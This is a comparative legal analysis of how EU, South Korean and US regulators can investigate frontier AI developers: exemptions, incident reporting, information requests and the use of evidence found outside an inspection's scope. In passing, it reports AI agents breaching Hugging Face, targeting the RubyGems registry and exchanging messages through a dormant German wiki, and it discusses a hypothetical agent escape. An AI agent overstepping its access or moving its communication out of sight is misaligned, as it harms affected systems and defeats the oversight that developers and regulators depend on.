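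Recital 97 also contains the main objection. Under it, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A company could put some research tools in that category, but it would be harder to include an agent that writes most of the code for its next product. The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which favours Apollo on the models that matter most here. But a recital can only help interpret the articles, not add to them, and the article on scope still refers to placing models on the market.

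Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research reads it narrowly, because another recital distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. It draws a comparison with the EU's chemicals law, REACH, under which scientific research means controlled work at laboratory scale. A model built to study how a fruit fly moves could qualify, but one that a company trains to sell, or uses to build its next product, would not, because scientific research would not be its sole purpose.

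Even if Apollo is right, its argument covers the Hugging Face breach only if OpenAI was also using the unreleased model for ordinary work. An evaluation before any deployment would still be exempt. To find out, the Commission would have to ask OpenAI how it was using the model at the time.

### Which incidents must a developer report?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but it did not formally report every incident. In May its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and independent security researchers made this public in September. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed it had received no formal report. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third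 incident, in which the agents used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed a report, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not filed one.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's decision to report the breach does not settle whether the law required it to, since a cautious company may report an incident that it thinks is exempt. The Commission encourages such reports. Its reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

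In the invented example, the fine would be invalid if the exemption covered the incident with the unreleased model, whatever a court thought of how the regulator obtained the logs. If employees were already using the model to build products, the developer might have had to report the incident, but only if it was serious enough to meet the Act's definition.

### Asking questions before the scope is settled

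A developer could argue that the Commission has no right to ask about an activity exempt from the Act. Article 91 allows the Commission to ask for information needed to assess compliance with the Act, and an exempt activity does not have to comply.

This objection would probably fail for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both sell models with systemic risk in the EU, so both are providers under the Act. Whether a particular test was exempt depends on facts that only the companies know, such as which models were involved, whether they were on sale, and what staff were using them for. If a company could refuse to answer simply by claiming the exemption, the Commission could never check the claim.

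EU competition law, where companies have challenged information requests for decades, supports the same conclusion. In *SEP v Commission* (1994), a Dutch electricity company refused to hand over a gas supply contract. The Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand a document that can legitimately be regarded as connected with the suspected infringement. The Commission does not first have to prove the infringement. A court would probably apply similar reasoning to the AI Act, whose test for information requests does not even mention suspicion.

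The records' location in the United States probably does not matter. In 2024 Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, asked the General Court to suspend a Commission inspection of its European subsidiaries, partly because officials wanted emails stored in China. The court's president refused, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2025. Those rulings concerned foreign subsidies and only decided whether to suspend the inspection, so they do not settle the question for AI developers.

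The Commission's power to demand information has limits. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a demand because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely. The Commission had sent the company a long and varied questionnaire more than two years after its first inspections, when it should have been able to explain its suspicions better. It could probably justify early, broad questions about the AI incidents, but it would have to explain much more carefully why it needed every record of every unreleased model.

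In the invented example, the regulator could have asked the developer how many serious incidents its models, including unreleased ones, had caused. If the question was within the regulator's powers, the regulator might have learned of the incident without inspecting any logs. The developer could still have argued that this incident was exempt, but it could not safely have given a misleading answer.

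### How a company can contest a request

A developer that disputes a request can first ask the Commission to narrow it, explain it or extend the deadline. It can also answer under protest, stating that it does not accept that the Act applies. This avoids a fine for not responding and lets the developer contest the Act's scope later, but it gives the Commission the information.

Whether a company can challenge a request in court depends on the request's form. Under competition law, a company may ignore a "simple" request, though it may not give a misleading answer to one. A request made by formal decision is binding, so the company can ask the General Court to annul it. The Act's rules on AI systems draw the same distinction, according to Mondaq.

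The position is less clear for models. The AI Office titled its August requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Yet Article 101, which sets the fines for ignoring a request, does not distinguish between simple and binding requests. The Commission could therefore tell a court that a simple request is not binding and cannot be challenged, while using the threat of a fine to get an answer. A developer would have good grounds to object, because a company that can be fined for ignoring a request should be able to challenge it without first risking the fine.

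If a company does get to court, a judge may suspend part of the demand while the case continues. In 2020 Facebook contested two competition requests that would have covered employees' private correspondence. The General Court's president suspended the duty to hand over the sensitive documents until the Commission had set up a procedure that let Facebook's lawyers object before any of those documents were added to the case file. A frontier developer might ask for similar treatment of model weights or unpatched security flaws.

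### Questions that force an admission

Companies under investigation have only a limited right to silence in EU law, which comes from *Orkem v Commission* (1989). The Commission suspected a cartel among makers of plastics and required Orkem, a French chemicals company, to answer questions. The Court of Justice held that a company must give facts it knows and hand over documents, even if these help to prove an infringement. But the Commission cannot force it to give answers that amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission has to prove that itself.

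The Court judged each question separately. It allowed factual questions about meetings between producers, including their circumstances and the capacity in which people had attended. It struck down questions that asked Orkem to describe the measures taken to support price initiatives, because Orkem could not have answered without admitting that it had taken part in price-fixing.

The AI Act's provisions on models do not repeat this rule, but it very likely applies to requests under Article 91 as well, because the Court based it on the rights of the defence, a general principle of EU law. Most of the reported questions to OpenAI and Anthropic would be lawful under it because they concern facts, such as how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and what the company changed afterwards. The Commission could also demand the logs. It could not require a company to explain why it had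 failed to assess a systemic risk adequately, because that question assumes a breach.

Incident reporting raises harder cases. When staff first learned of an escape is a factual question, but to say when they realised it was a *serious incident*, the company must apply the legal definition to its own conduct. If it had never reported the escape, its answer could establish most of the infringement. It is safer for the Commission to ask what happened and what harm followed, then decide for itself whether this was a serious incident.

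The *Orkem* protection covers only compelled answers, so the title of the August requests matters here too. In *Dalmine v Commission* (2007), the Court of Justice rejected a steel-tube maker's complaint that the Commission had asked it self-incriminating questions, because the company had been free not to answer. If requests under Article 91 are voluntary, a developer that answers an incriminating question may lose the protection. If they are binding, it can refuse that question and answer the rest. Until a court decides whether they are binding, a careful developer would state in its reply that it is answering only because it faces a fine.

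## What EU courts do with evidence found outside an inspection's scope

When a developer opens its systems for an evaluation, officials may read things that nobody asked for, like the incident logs in the invented example, whereas a developer that answers an information request knows what it has handed over. No EU court has ruled on such evidence under the AI Act. The most developed case law comes from competition inspections, or dawn raids, in which Commission officials arrive unannounced to look for evidence of cartels or abuse of market power.

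### Stating the subject and purpose

Regulation 1/2003 governs the Commission's procedure in competition cases. Under Article 20(4), a decision ordering a company to submit to an inspection must state the inspection's subject and purpose. The company can then judge whether the intrusion is justified and how far it must cooperate.

An inspection decision can still be fairly general. In *Red Bull and Others v Commission* (2025), the General Court upheld an inspection of the energy drink company based on three suspicions: that it paid shops to stop stocking competitors' larger cans, ran a campaign to discredit those cans, and agreed with other producers to limit their sale. The Commission had to say as precisely as possible what it was looking for and how it thought Red Bull was involved, but it did not have to define the market exactly, give dates, classify the conduct legally or reveal its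 evidence. Inspections come early in a case and would be of little use if officials could ask only for documents they could already identify.

The Commission must, however, have sufficiently serious grounds for suspicion, and the courts check them for each part of an inspection. In July 2025 the General Court ruled on raids at the tyre maker Michelin over suspected price-fixing. Mondaq's *Fishing expedition or legitimate dawn raid* explains that the Commission had described a main period and an earlier one, which the court examined separately. The court found enough grounds for the main period but annulled the inspection decision for the period before 16 January 2019. The Commission therefore cannot use evidence it seized about those years, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025).

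### Documents found by chance

Article 28(1) of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to use information from an inspection only for the purpose for which it acquired the information. The leading case on this limit predates the regulation and concerns a similar rule in its predecessor.

In October 1983 Commission officials inspected several companies over a suspected cartel in polypropylene, a plastic. They obtained information that pointed to cartels in two other plastics, PVC and polyethylene, and in January 1987 the Commission used it to justify inspecting Dow's Dutch subsidiary. Dow objected that the Commission had gathered the information for a different case.

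In *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), the Court of Justice distinguished between using a document as proof and using it as a lead. The Commission may not rely on evidence unrelated to the subject or purpose of the inspection that produced it, because this would seriously endanger the company's rights of defence. But if officials happen to find signs of another infringement, the Commission may open a new inquiry "to verify or supplement" the information. The Court thought a ban would hinder enforcement and was not needed to protect the company. Dow lost because the Commission had used the material from the polypropylene inspection only to open a new inquiry.

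A document that the Commission could at first use only as a lead can become evidence if the Commission requests it again in a new inquiry. In *Limburgse Vinyl Maatschappij* (2002), an appeal over the PVC cartel, the Court held that a document is not permanently protected just because the Commission first obtained it in another case. In practice, *Dow Benelux* therefore gives a company mostly procedural protection. The company gets a second decision that states the new subject, and can challenge that decision, but it will often have to hand over the same document.

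In April 2016 officials inspected the Czech railway company České dráhy over suspected predatory pricing on the Prague–Ostrava line. They found three documents that led the Commission to order a second inspection in June, according to Cuatrecasas' *České dráhy saga*. The General Court upheld the second inspection decision in *České dráhy v Commission* (2018), and the Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal in 2020. The Commission later fined the company €31.94 million for an alleged cartel with the Austrian railway ÖBB over used railway cars, a finding that České dráhy disputes.

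### Inspectors who knew what else to look for

In March 2011 the Commission inspected Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, over possible preferential treatment of its own subsidiaries. Before the inspection, the Commission told its inspectors about a separate complaint concerning possible discrimination by DUSS, a Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that runs freight terminals. The inspection decision did not cover that complaint, but the inspectors found documents about DUSS. The Commission adopted a second decision on 30 March, while the first inspection was still going on, and carried out a third inspection in July, according to Noerr's *Dawn raids*.

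The Commission said that it had briefed the inspectors on the other complaint only to give them background. Advocate General Wahl, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, did not believe this. He thought the only plausible reason for the briefing was to have the inspectors "keep their eyes peeled" for evidence on that complaint, as quoted in Chillin'Competition's *On dawn raids and the ECJ's Judgment in Deutsche Bahn* (2015). He saw no difference between inspecting without a valid decision and using a valid one to search for something it did not cover.

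The Court largely agreed in *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015). It held that inspectors need background information, but that all of it must relate to the subject of the inspection. The officials already knew about the DUSS complaint when they seized documents on it, so the Court did not treat the documents as a chance find. It annulled the second and third inspection decisions.

The judgment is strict in that it annulled the later decisions even though the Commission had the complaint about DUSS before the first inspection began, and so might have been able to justify inspecting DUSS without the seized documents. As Chillin'Competition points out, the Commission could have avoided the problem by naming both suspicions in one decision or adopting two decisions at the start.

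The judgment had few consequences for Deutsche Bahn itself. The Commission had already closed the first case by accepting commitments from the company, and it did not pursue the allegations behind the annulled decisions, as Lexgo's *Information seized during dawn raids must relate to subject matter* reports.

### Grounds obtained unlawfully

The Commission can also make a mistake before the inspection. In February 2017 it ordered inspections of several French retail groups, including Casino and Les Mousquetaires, which it suspected of exchanging information illegally. It had obtained much of its information from interviews with their suppliers, but had not recorded the interviews properly.

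The General Court thought the duty to record interviews did not yet apply because the Commission had not formally opened an investigation. The Court of Justice overruled it. The duty applies whenever the Commission interviews someone to collect information about the subject of an investigation, before or after the formal opening (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court sets aside in part the judgments of the General Court*, 2023). The Commission's notes of the interviews could not replace a recording because it had not shown them to the suppliers for approval, according to Lexgo's *French supermarket dawn raids down the drain*. Without the interviews, the Commission no longer had serious enough grounds for suspicion, so the Court annulled the inspection decisions.

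Annulling an inspection decision limits how the Commission can use the documents it collected. In Dow's case, the president of the Court of Justice refused an interim order to stop the Commission from using material from the 1987 inspection. The president reasoned that Dow did not need the order because the Commission could not use the documents to prove an infringement if the Court later annulled the inspection decision. Annulment also invalidates any new inspection decision based exclusively on those documents, according to Covington's *General Court partially annuls dawn raid decisions* (2020). On that view, a new decision can survive if it has other support.

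Lexgo describes a Spanish case in which the ferry operator Transmediterránea escaped a €48.2 million fine because the competition authority did not have enough evidence left after a court annulled the inspection.

In these cases, the EU courts protected companies against some uses of derivative evidence, but they have not adopted a general rule that everything found through an unlawful inspection is unusable.

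### Misconduct during a lawful inspection

Red Bull also complained that officials had copied the data of employees who had nothing to do with the countries named in the decision, looked through many employees' phones, and hung up a receptionist's telephone to stop a call to security. The Commission disputed Red Bull's account of how the inspection began.

The General Court judges a decision by the facts and law at the time the Commission adopted it, so nothing officials did afterwards could make the inspection decision invalid. The court therefore did not examine which side was right. It applied the same reasoning to the Commission's choice to continue the inspection in Brussels. Officials had taken five terabytes of data and requested another 16.6, according to LexBlog, and expected to need at least six months to go through it.

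If the Commission fines Red Bull, the company can still raise these complaints by arguing that the fine depends on unlawfully obtained evidence. It could also sue for damages. In the meantime the Commission keeps the copies, and a company that wants to know what officials are reading has to send people to watch. The Commission agreed to pay Red Bull's extra costs of doing this, such as travel, but not its lawyers' fees. The General Court upheld that refusal in April 2026, and Red Bull has appealed, according to EU Law Radar.

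Deutsche Bahn had an easier route to court because the Commission had based further decisions on the irregular search, and the company could challenge those decisions immediately.

### Unlawfully obtained evidence in general

Outside these rules on inspections, EU courts are fairly willing to accept unlawfully obtained evidence. No EU statute lists the kinds of evidence that the Commission may not use to prove an infringement. The courts assess evidence freely, mainly for its reliability.

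*Goldfish v Commission* (2016) concerned a cartel among traders in North Sea shrimps. While inspecting one trader, officials found secret recordings it had made of its telephone calls with a competitor, Heiploeg. Heiploeg argued that the Commission could not use the recordings, because making them had breached its right to privacy.

The General Court allowed the recordings to be used as evidence, even assuming the trader had made them illegally. The Commission had neither made the recordings nor asked for them, and had found them during a lawful inspection. Heiploeg had been able to hear them and comment on them, and other evidence also supported the finding of a cartel. The judgment therefore concerns evidence that an authority obtains lawfully after someone else has made it illegally.

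*WebMindLicenses* (2015) is stricter because the authorities themselves had gathered the evidence. The company had licensed the know-how for running a website to a firm in Madeira. Hungary's tax authority thought the arrangement was a sham to avoid Hungarian value added tax. To prove it, the authority used telephone calls intercepted and emails seized in a separate criminal investigation.

The Court of Justice allowed evidence from one investigation to be used in another on certain conditions. Because Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications, the law had to permit both the original interception and the tax authority's later use of the material, and both had to be necessary. The company also had to be able to see the evidence and respond to it. If the national court found that these conditions had not been met, it had to disregard the evidence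 and annul the tax decision if nothing else supported it.

The judgment requires a court to exclude evidence for a breach of a fundamental right, even if the evidence is perfectly reliable, but not for every procedural mistake.

### The invented example under the AI Act

Whether these rules apply to a frontier developer depends on their source. Courts can extend to AI Act investigations the rules they derived from the rights of the defence or the Charter, but they have less reason to extend rules that rest on the wording of a competition statute.

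| Rule in competition cases | Main source | Likely position for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The authority must state a subject and purpose | Article 20(4), rights of defence | The AI Act has its own version |
| A find on another matter is not direct proof | Article 28(1), rights of defence | Probably applies by analogy |
| A chance find may prompt a new inquiry | Case law | Very probably applies |
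| Officials may not receive briefings on an unrelated suspicion | Articles 20(4) and 28(1) | Arguable by analogy |
| The authority needs serious grounds for suspicion | Protection against arbitrary intervention | Unclear for evaluations, not required for information requests |
| The authority must record interviews | Competition statutes | Does not apply without another legal basis |
| Courts disregard evidence taken in breach of privacy rights | The Charter | Applies directly |

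A pending case may show how readily the courts extend the rules on inspections. Nuctech is challenging an inspection of its subsidiaries under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, an EU law on state support from outside the Union. It could not get the inspection suspended, but its main challenge continues. This is the first challenge to an inspection under that law, according to VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), and the General Court heard it on 14 April. Nuctech argues, among other things, that the Commission had too little factual basis for the inspection and exceeded its powers by demanding data held on a non-EU company's servers (Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*).

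If the Commission is the regulator in the example, the developer would first challenge the fine by arguing that, under *Dow Benelux*, the Commission may not use the logs as proof because they concern another model and another breach. The Commission would answer that the Court relied partly on an express purpose limit, whereas the AI Act's rule for models only restricts what the Commission requests and how long it keeps the data. The developer probably has the better argument, because the Court also relied on the duty to state a purpose, which the Act imposes for evaluations too. That duty would protect developers very little if the Commission could use whatever it found for any purpose. The developer's argument would be weaker if the Commission had ordered the evaluation to check compliance, because the reporting failure would then fall within the evaluation's purpose.

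A developer could also rely on the Charter. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights held that an order to let tax officials copy a company's server interfered with its rights, though it found the interference justified. Reading a developer's logs through an employee account is similar to copying its server. If the AI Act allows access only to the model under evaluation, no law permitted the staff to read the other logs, and a court would have to disregard them under *WebMindLicenses*.

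The Commission's best reply is that the developer supplied the accounts and could have restricted them. That argument would have some force if the developer had volunteered wider access than the Commission demanded, but much less if it gave access to everything because the Commission had ordered employee-level access under threat of a fine.

Although system logs are usually more reliable than anyone's memory of a phone call, *Goldfish* would not help the Commission much in the example, because its own staff went beyond the decision. The same is probably true if outside experts do the evaluation, since they act on the Commission's behalf. *Goldfish* would matter if an employee secretly copied the logs and sent them to the AI Office unprompted. The Commission could then argue that it had broken no rule, and the developer would have to challenge the reliability of the copies or show that it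 had no fair chance to respond to them.

If the court disregarded the logs, it would annul the fine unless other evidence proved the breach. The Commission's safest course would therefore be to stop reading them and send the developer an information request for the incident file. Under *Orkem*, the developer would have to hand over the file even if it helped to prove the breach. *Dow Benelux* and *Limburgse Vinyl* suggest that the Commission could then use the file as proof if its staff had come across the logs by chance, for example because the testing tool displayed them beside the evaluated model's logs.

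Suppose instead that the AI Office had heard rumours of the incident and told its staff about them before the evaluation, and that the staff then searched the developer's logs for the name of the unreleased model. This resembles *Deutsche Bahn*, and the developer could ask the General Court to annul the new request if it was binding. A search history would be strong evidence that staff had not found the logs by chance, but the Commission may order the developer to disable the logging that would preserve it.

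Even then, the developer might lose, because the Commission can send an information request under the AI Act without suspecting anything. The inspection cases depend partly on the rule that the Commission needs serious grounds for suspicion before it raids a company, so a raid may have no basis once a court excludes the unlawfully obtained grounds. With an information request, the Commission could argue that it would have been entitled to send the same request even if its staff had never seen the logs.

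The developer would reply that in *Deutsche Bahn* the earlier complaint also gave the Commission a lawful source for its suspicion, and the Commission still lost. It could add that the Commission should not benefit from a search it had no right to make. No court has decided between these arguments. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show an independent reason for the request, such as a report by outside security researchers, or if it had sent the same questions to every large developer.

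VBB (2026) reports that in June 2026 the General Court confirmed in a competition case that the Commission may require a company to provide communications on personal devices that staff use for work. If that applies under the AI Act, a new request could also cover messages about the incident on engineers' own phones, which could then become evidence.

The developer would have difficulty getting any of this before a judge early. Under *Red Bull*, it could not challenge the evaluation decision by relying on what staff did while carrying it out. It would normally have to wait until the Commission imposed a fine or adopted another decision it could challenge. By then the AI Office's staff would have known about the incident for months or years, and a court ruling could not change that.

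In a chatbot inspection under the 2026 amendments, the developer would have less protection than Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003 gives, because the new purpose limit allows any use of the evidence under the AI Act. The developer could still object if officials searched outside the subject stated in their decision.

All these cases concern fines, taxes or further investigation. None decides whether the Commission could stop a dangerous model using logs that its staff had no right to read. A court might be reluctant to make the Commission ignore a serious and immediate risk, and under *Dow Benelux* the Commission can at least investigate what it finds by chance.

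## South Korea's investigation power under its AI Basic Act

For general-purpose models, the European Commission relies on information requests and remote access. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, instead lets officials enter a developer's offices and read its records, but gives them no express power to test a model. It also gives them very little leverage over a developer that refuses.

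### What Article 40 allows

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which oversees the Act, holds the investigation power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the ministry may investigate suspected breaches of three sets of duties under Article 40: labelling AI-generated content, taking safety measures for models above a computing threshold, and managing the risks of "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare and energy. The ministry can demand data or send officials to a company's premises to examine business records and other documents. If it confirms a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it.

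The ministry added Article 40, the investigation power, to the bill on the day a parliamentary subcommittee met to settle the text in November 2024, and lawmakers passed it without much discussion, Asia Economy reported. The ministry told them it needed the power for problems such as deepfake crimes, so the article does not seem to have been designed with frontier developers in mind.

Under Article 40, the ministry can start an investigation if it suspects a violation or receives a report from outside. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) describes the first ground, and Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* mentions the second. Korean start-ups feared that a competitor's complaint could tie them up in an investigation they could not afford. The draft enforcement decree of September 2025 partly addressed this concern by allowing,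 but not requiring, the ministry to skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if a complaint was frivolous or meant to obstruct officials.

ITIF, a US think tank that generally favours light regulation, objected that the power lacked clear limits and asked the ministry to specify what data it could request and for what purposes. However, anyone who learns a company's confidential information while carrying out duties under the Act and leaks it faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000).

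The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent provision for models. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in California and damaged the accounts of Korean users, the ministry could cite the effect in Korea as grounds for applying the Act.

Investigating the escape would be much harder. Korean officials cannot inspect an office in San Francisco, and a developer's Seoul office is unlikely to hold its training records or incident logs. Large foreign providers with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative. This duty applies, for example, to a company that had revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, or that has a million daily Korean users. The representative submits the developer's safety results to the ministry and helps with other duties, but does not have to keep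 a copy of the developer's logs.

### Which models the safety duties cover

Article 32 sets the duties that matter most for frontier developers. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life cycle, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives three conditions for these duties, all of which a model must meet:

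- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it
- it uses state-of-the-art technology
- it is likely to have a broad and significant effect on fundamental rights.

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model has systemic risk. When the Act took effect, the Korean government believed that no model in the world met the conditions, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, had estimated in 2025 that xAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. Unless the government disputed such estimates, it must have thought that the most powerful models failed one of the other two conditions, presumably the one on fundamental rights. If the government still reads that condition so strictly, the ministry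 has no reason to suspect a breach of Article 32 and therefore no ground for investigating a frontier developer's safety measures.

ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법…배포자·딥페이크·안전성 등 '수술대'* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the ministry was considering replacing the computing-power threshold with a test based on actual risk. The ministry had said that a developer would have to run tens of thousands of graphics processors for months to reach the 10²⁶ threshold, and that no Korean company was covered in practice.

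In August the ministry was still drafting the notice on how to carry out the Article 32 duties. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group, asked it to wait until the wider revision of the Act was finished (BSA, 2026, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안*). Members of the National Assembly had introduced nine amendment bills in about six weeks (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would require companies to define in advance what their AI agents may do.

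### Small fines and a long grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, which is 0.003% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of 1 trillion won. The Commission could fine the same company a thousand times as much.

Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists the only three grounds on which the ministry can impose a fine: failing to tell users in advance that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. If a developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry must therefore find the breach and order the developer to correct it, and can impose a fine only if the developer disobeys.

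Refusing an inspection is not among the three grounds for a fine in Article 43, although Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists it as one. The ministry could not easily use a corrective order instead, because such an order requires a breach of one of the Act's duties, and the ministry wants to inspect because it has not yet proved one. Staff who used violence against the inspectors, or deceived them with forged records, could be prosecuted under Korea's Criminal Act for obstructing officials. A peaceful refusal involves neither, and Article 40 does not provide for forced entry.

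The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year, until at least January 2027, during which it will generally not investigate or impose fines. It makes exceptions for cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. Officials have said they may extend the period. No investigation under Article 40 is publicly known as of early December 2026.

Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee argued in November that the AI Basic Act lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident, as 김 reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026).

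The ministry can also investigate companies after a suspected cyberattack. Under a separate law in force since 1 October 2026, a committee considers whether the ministry should investigate a suspected security breach on its own initiative and whether officials need access to the workplace, according to Asia Economy. This would probably be most useful for finding out what happened to the victim, such as what an escaped agent did inside a Korean company's systems. Officials would not necessarily learn what the agent's developer had known beforehand.

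### The general law on investigations

Article 40 is short because the Framework Act on Administrative Investigations, passed in 2007, supplies most of the procedure. That Act governs inspections and demands for information by Korean authorities generally, though it exempts some fields, including taxation, from most of its rules.

Article 4 sets out its basic principles. An authority must keep an investigation to the minimum necessary for its purpose and may not abuse its powers for other ends. It should aim to bring companies into compliance more than to punish them. Article 4 also limits the purposes for which findings may be used more strictly than the EU does for AI models. Unless another statute allows it, an authority may not pass on what it learns or use it for anything but the investigation's original purpose.

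Under Article 5, an authority needs a statutory basis to investigate a company unless the company cooperates voluntarily. A company may refuse a request for voluntary cooperation.

Officials must normally give written notice seven days before a compulsory inspection. The notice must include the inspection's purpose, place, period and scope, the documents the company should produce and the penalties for refusal. If the company might destroy evidence, officials can inspect without advance notice, but they then present the document when they arrive. They generally may not inspect before sunrise or after sunset, except during the company's business hours or with its consent.

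Article 23 limits inspectors to investigating what the notice covers. To look into a related matter, they must first tell the company why and what they intend to examine, though they can do this orally. The company may have a lawyer present and may record the inspection, so a developer in Korea could keep its own evidence of what officials opened. This may be impossible in an EU evaluation.

The Framework Act does not specify what happens to a decision if officials break these rules.

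### Decisions based on unlawful investigations

The Supreme Court of Korea has answered that question mostly in tax cases, and its answers are stricter than those of the EU courts.

In decision 2004Du12070 (2006), the Court held a value added tax assessment unlawful because the tax office had audited the same tax and period twice, which Korean tax law generally forbids. In decision 2012Du911 (2014), the tax office had selected a taxpayer for audit although none of the grounds for selection listed in the law applied. The Court reasoned that the constitutional principle of due process binds all state action, not only criminal prosecutions, and that an assessment based on such an audit is unlawful unless there are special circumstances.

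An improper motive can also make an audit's findings unusable. In decision 2016Du47659 (2016), a tax official had started an audit at an acquaintance's request, to put pressure on one side of a private land dispute. The Court treated this as a serious defect, so the tax office could not base an assessment on the findings.

The most far-reaching ruling is decision 2016Du55421 (2017), which also concerned a forbidden repeat audit. The Supreme Court held that the audit itself made the tax assessment unlawful, except in special cases such as the mere correction of an error in the original assessment. The tax office could not save its assessment by showing that it had not relied on material from the second audit, or that it would have reached the same result without that material. An EU court would instead ask whether the remaining evidence was enough.

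These rulings depend partly on detailed protections in tax law that have no equivalent in the AI Basic Act. But the Court has also annulled decisions in other fields. In decision 2014Du46850 (2016), it held that police could not take away a driving licence based on a blood test done without the driver's consent or a warrant.

The Court does not treat every irregularity this way. In Decision 2006Du9498 (2009), it upheld an order to carry out a detailed survey of possibly contaminated soil, even though state auditors had led the initial survey and the power to conduct it belonged to the regional government. A developer would therefore have to show that officials had broken a rule that protects companies, not merely that the wrong people had taken part.

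### The invented example in Korea

Suppose the ministry suspects that a developer has neglected cyber risk in a released model that meets the three conditions in Article 32. It notifies the developer that officials will inspect its Seoul office. Staff there lend the officials an employee account, which the officials use to read logs about an incident with an unreleased model.

The fine would fail regardless of the logs, because failure to report an incident is not one of the three grounds in Article 43. The ministry could at most order the developer to improve its incident monitoring or submit missing safety results, and fine it if it disobeyed. Even that order would require a breach of Article 32, which requires developers to monitor incidents and submit the results of their safety measures but does not expressly require a separate report on each incident. The ministry would also have to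 show that the unreleased model itself met the conditions. A broad effect on fundamental rights might be hard to show for a model that only a few employees have used.

If the ministry did issue a corrective order, the developer could contest it under the Framework Act. The notice covered cyber risk in one model. The officials might have been able to extend the inspection lawfully, for example if both models used the same safeguards, since the incident would then be related to the matter in the notice. But they probably broke Article 23 by reading on without telling the developer that they were extending the inspection.

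The ministry would have more room to argue about the purpose limit. It could argue that the original purpose was to enforce the AI Basic Act and that it used the logs for that purpose. The developer would answer that the notice has to state a specific purpose, and that this requirement would be pointless if officials could later replace that purpose with enforcement of the whole statute. The developer's reading fits the Framework Act better.

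It is less certain whether a court would then annul the order. The tax cases favour the developer, because officials went beyond a limit that exists to protect the company under investigation. The ministry would rely on the soil case and argue that its officials were at least entitled to be in the office and to inspect the developer's safety records. It could also point out that the developer had supplied the account, though only for a different task.

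If the ministry put the logs aside and sent a fresh demand for the incident file, the developer would cite the 2017 ruling, in which a tax assessment was invalid even though its evidence came from a lawful source. The ministry would answer that tax law forbade the second audit outright, whereas nothing forbids it to investigate an incident for the first time. The ministry's argument seems stronger, unless officials used the inspection as a pretext to search for the logs. In that case the developer could also cite the ruling on improper motives.

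A developer has less reason to regret cooperating than it would in Europe. A fine for neglecting safety duties can only follow an order, so a company that admits a problem and fixes it pays nothing. The Framework Act also lets authorities set up self-reporting schemes and accept a company's own report in place of an investigation, as long as they have no reason to distrust it. The ministry could create such a scheme for AI incidents, but it would have to offer something other than relief from fines. A developer can refuse an inspection without penalty and faces a fine of at most 30 million won, so it has little to gain from immunity.

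## When a United States inspector needs a warrant or a subpoena

In the United States, a developer's right to refuse an inspection depends largely on whether the officials have a warrant or a subpoena. A statute must authorise the inspection, and the inspection must comply with the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The amendment binds federal, state and city officials. It has protected companies since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), as the Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, pointed out in a court brief.

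### Statutory authority

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license frontier models. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise powers of great economic or political importance. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give officials such powers, but it is only a bill. In 2023, the Biden administration relied on an older law, the Defense Production Act, to demand reports on AI training.

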